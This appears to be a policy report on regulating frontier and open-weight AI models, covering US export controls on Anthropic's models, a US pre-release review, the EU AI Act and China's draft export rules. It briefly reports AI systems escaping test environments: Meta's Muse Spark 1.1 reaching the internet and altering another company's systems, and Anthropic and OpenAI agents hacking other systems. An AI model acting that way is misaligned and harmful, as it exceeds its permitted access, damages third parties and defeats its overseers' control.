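The letter relied on two meanings of "export". One was sending the model out of the country, and the other was a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, a company that showed secret chip designs to a visiting foreign engineer might have exported them to the engineer's home country, even if the designs never left the United States.

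According to Harvard Law Review, a customer of Fable 5 probably does not receive a release of this kind. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government might reply that a foreign company could distill the model from enough of its answers. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation seems even further from a release, because it produces a different model with some of the same skills.

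The provisions the Commerce Department cited were also an awkward fit. One concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and identified no such use. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export.

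The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Three days later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

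Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale would be based on how much ability the bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the bypass behind the directive would have scored low on added ability.

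The withdrawal left open whether the Commerce Department could do the same again. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen the department's position. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. That would help with hosted models but not with weights that people can download.

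### Why export controls weaken after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where many people depend on a few suppliers. Publishing the weights removes the most obvious chokepoint because, for export control, it is like sending them to every country at once.

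*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces American controls on AI from October 2022, when the US tightened limits on advanced chips for China, to January 2025, when it first controlled model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and excluded open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes this exclusion to the fact that open weights are practically impossible to contain after publication. The Trump administration rescinded the control in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

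Export controls on models have a precedent in the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says the attempt failed because code is easy to copy, whereas controls on physical goods work reasonably well because officials can trace them.

The comparison fits weights better than it fits the computers that run them. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs dozens of chips, which are physical goods, but a gang can rent them for the length of an attack. Limits on chip exports are therefore more likely to slow a foreign developer's next model than to stop criminals from using one that has already been released.

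Governments can intervene most effectively with developers, before a model is released. The United States, the European Union and China have all moved towards checks at this stage, but they treat open weights very differently.

### The American review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

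The order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this the order's most important clause. In practice, developers have had reason to cooperate. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. At the time, Anthropic's two best models were still offline for most customers.

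The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what a developer must do to pass.

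The framework apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which opposed officials' suggestions that the government would restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks open models should go through the same review as closed ones.

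His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a test of its hacking ability, a mistake by the testing company let it reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy describes, version 1.2 would get less official scrutiny than version 1.1, even though Meta could not recall the weights once they were published.

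A review of an open model can include a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which does not depend on the model's safeguards. This answers the common objection that reviewing those safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, and it does so better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also get rid of a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. MacCarthy's reply is weak because distilling a strong model takes a great many requests and a second model to train, while removing the refusals from published weights can take minutes.

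### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. If a company publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for other companies that build on the model. It still has to adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

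The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

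A common rule of thumb shows roughly where the threshold lies:

*training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text*

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would cross the EU threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Developers of several older open-weight models reported training on more than that, so Kimi K3 probably crossed the threshold too. Crossing the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 160 trillion tokens.

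A threshold based on computing power can miss a jump in hacking ability like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The Commission can designate such models individually, but only if it learns of the ability in time.

The exemption also depends on the licence, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a model counts as open-source only if its licence lets people use, change and share it without conditions such as a ban on commercial use. GLM-5.3 might therefore lose the exemption because Z.ai requires the largest cloud companies to pass a security review. If so, the rules give developers a small incentive to drop conditions that might reduce misuse.

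The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

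The first formal cases will probably concern closed models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such testing. If they are right, the consequences would be worst for open-weight models, because the Commission's powers would begin only when the developer put the model on the market, and by then anyone could have a copy.

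If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of an open-weight model, the developer would have to stop offering it in the EU. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules may matter more than American or European ones. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and "controllability" (Webster, 2026). Some observers took the speech to mean that open releases would continue whatever the risk. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

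On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but could let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface without permission. The ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

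The American directive treated foreign access to a model as an export, whereas the Chinese draft exempts such access. The Chinese approach seems to fit the technology better, because a company can still monitor foreign customers who use a model on the company's own computers.

The draft is lenient towards open source, exempting technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. This would presumably include the published weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Companies could get a licence for new open-source exports through a simplified procedure. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

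The draft evidently did not end open releases, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The draft's effect will depend on what officials require in the simplified procedure. Collecting only a form would change little, but requiring a test of hacking ability would give China the check before publication that the American framework apparently omits.

### Licences, hosting sites and cloud companies

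Private companies also set rules for open-weight models through licences, which state what users may do. Some licences, such as the MIT licence, allow almost any use of the software they cover. Stricter terms, such as Meta's ban on military use, give the developer grounds to sue, but, like takedown notices, they are unlikely to deter criminals.

Hosting sites act earlier, when somebody uploads or downloads a file. Hugging Face lets developers ask for a user's details, or approve each user, before a download. It can also remove models, though the many altered models on the site suggest it seldom removes one just for lacking safeguards.

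MacCarthy thinks governments should make more use of the companies that host and run models. Someone who wants a banned model has to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. He says a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share weights around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would mainly affect law-abiding users.

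They are probably thinking of different attackers. A beginner might give up if the download link disappeared. A group that keeps up with new models would save the files on the first day or get them by torrent, as people did with Llama. MacCarthy also accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on the most dangerous models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes liability instead of a ban. Commercial distributors of open-weight models would bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for harm they could have foreseen. The proposal draws on the EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability would give distributors a reason to examine a model before offering it, but it would be hard to apply. A victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and investigators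 can rarely establish that.

Cloud companies are the only private companies in this chain that still deal with a group after it has obtained the weights. A group without its own hardware has to rent some, and the cloud company can demand proof of identity, respond to complaints about attacks and close the account. But the company may not know which model a customer is running, and a group could avoid cloud companies by running a compressed model on its own computer.

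| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | When it acts | Does it reach a group that already has the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June | Anthropic | While Anthropic hosts the models | No |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished, apparently excludes open weights | Developers that take part | Before release | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August | Developers that offer models in the EU | Mainly at release and afterwards | No, though the Commission can stop further distribution |
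| Chinese export controls | Draft, with registration required meanwhile | Exporters of listed technologies | Before export | No |
| Licence terms | Vary by model | People who use the model | After a breach, through the courts | On paper, but criminals can ignore them |
| Hosting rules | Vary by site | People who upload or download | At upload or download | No |
| Cloud companies' conditions | Vary by company | Customers who rent hardware | While the model runs | Yes, if the group rents hardware and the company notices |
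| Laws against hacking | In force in most countries | Everyone | Usually after an attack | Yes, if police can identify and arrest its members |

Laws against hacking apply whichever model an attacker used. Uren describes a series of cases against Scattered Spider, a loose network of young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two members to five and a half years each for breaking into the computer network of Transport for London, which runs much of the city's public transport, in 2024. The punishment came about two years after the attack, and criminals in countries that do not cooperate with the police may never face a court.

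### Research, competition and releases from other countries

Restrictions on open weights would affect many people who have nothing to do with hacking. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy the main benefit of openness. Researchers could no longer download and test a model without asking permission, while a malicious user inside the country would face no export rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) tries to limit this harm by restricting only the most capable models. Its success would depend on choosing the capability threshold well and adjusting it as defences improved.

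American restrictions might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway.

Another worry is that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition. In July, Anthropic set out its position on open weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) summarises it as supporting open models where the risks are limited, along with tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The law firm considers the concern about hacking credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source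 close to the administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

These suspicions are reasonable, but a compulsory test need not favour anyone if it applies equally to open and closed models. The cost is a bigger problem, because a company like OpenAI can afford to train a worst-case version of its model, while a small developer might have to give up publishing. Having a government laboratory run the tests, as CAISI and AISI already do for some models, would spread the cost more fairly.

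The most common objection to export controls is that other countries will publish what one country holds back. Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models. While Fable 5 was under export control, anyone anywhere could download GLM-5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* predicts that programmers in Jakarta or Nairobi will not build on American models that Washington can turn off at short notice. A second article in Just Security says that ending American open releases would probably not slow China's progress and would spread Chinese models further. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees this as a commercial strategy in which Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products around them.

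The objection is strong when only one country imposes a ban. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table", as was adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Such measures could hurt Moonshot or Z.ai, but they would not remove Kimi K3 from computers that already have it. Uren opposed an outright ban on foreign models partly because American defenders, such as Hugging Face, had come to rely on them.

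The objection is weaker against checks that several countries adopt. Only a few developers can train a model close to the best, and most of them are in China and the United States, so those two governments could together cover most important releases. Uren expected both to tighten their rules and suspected that the "golden age" of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending. By early December, China had a draft that was lenient towards open source, and the American framework apparently left out open weights.
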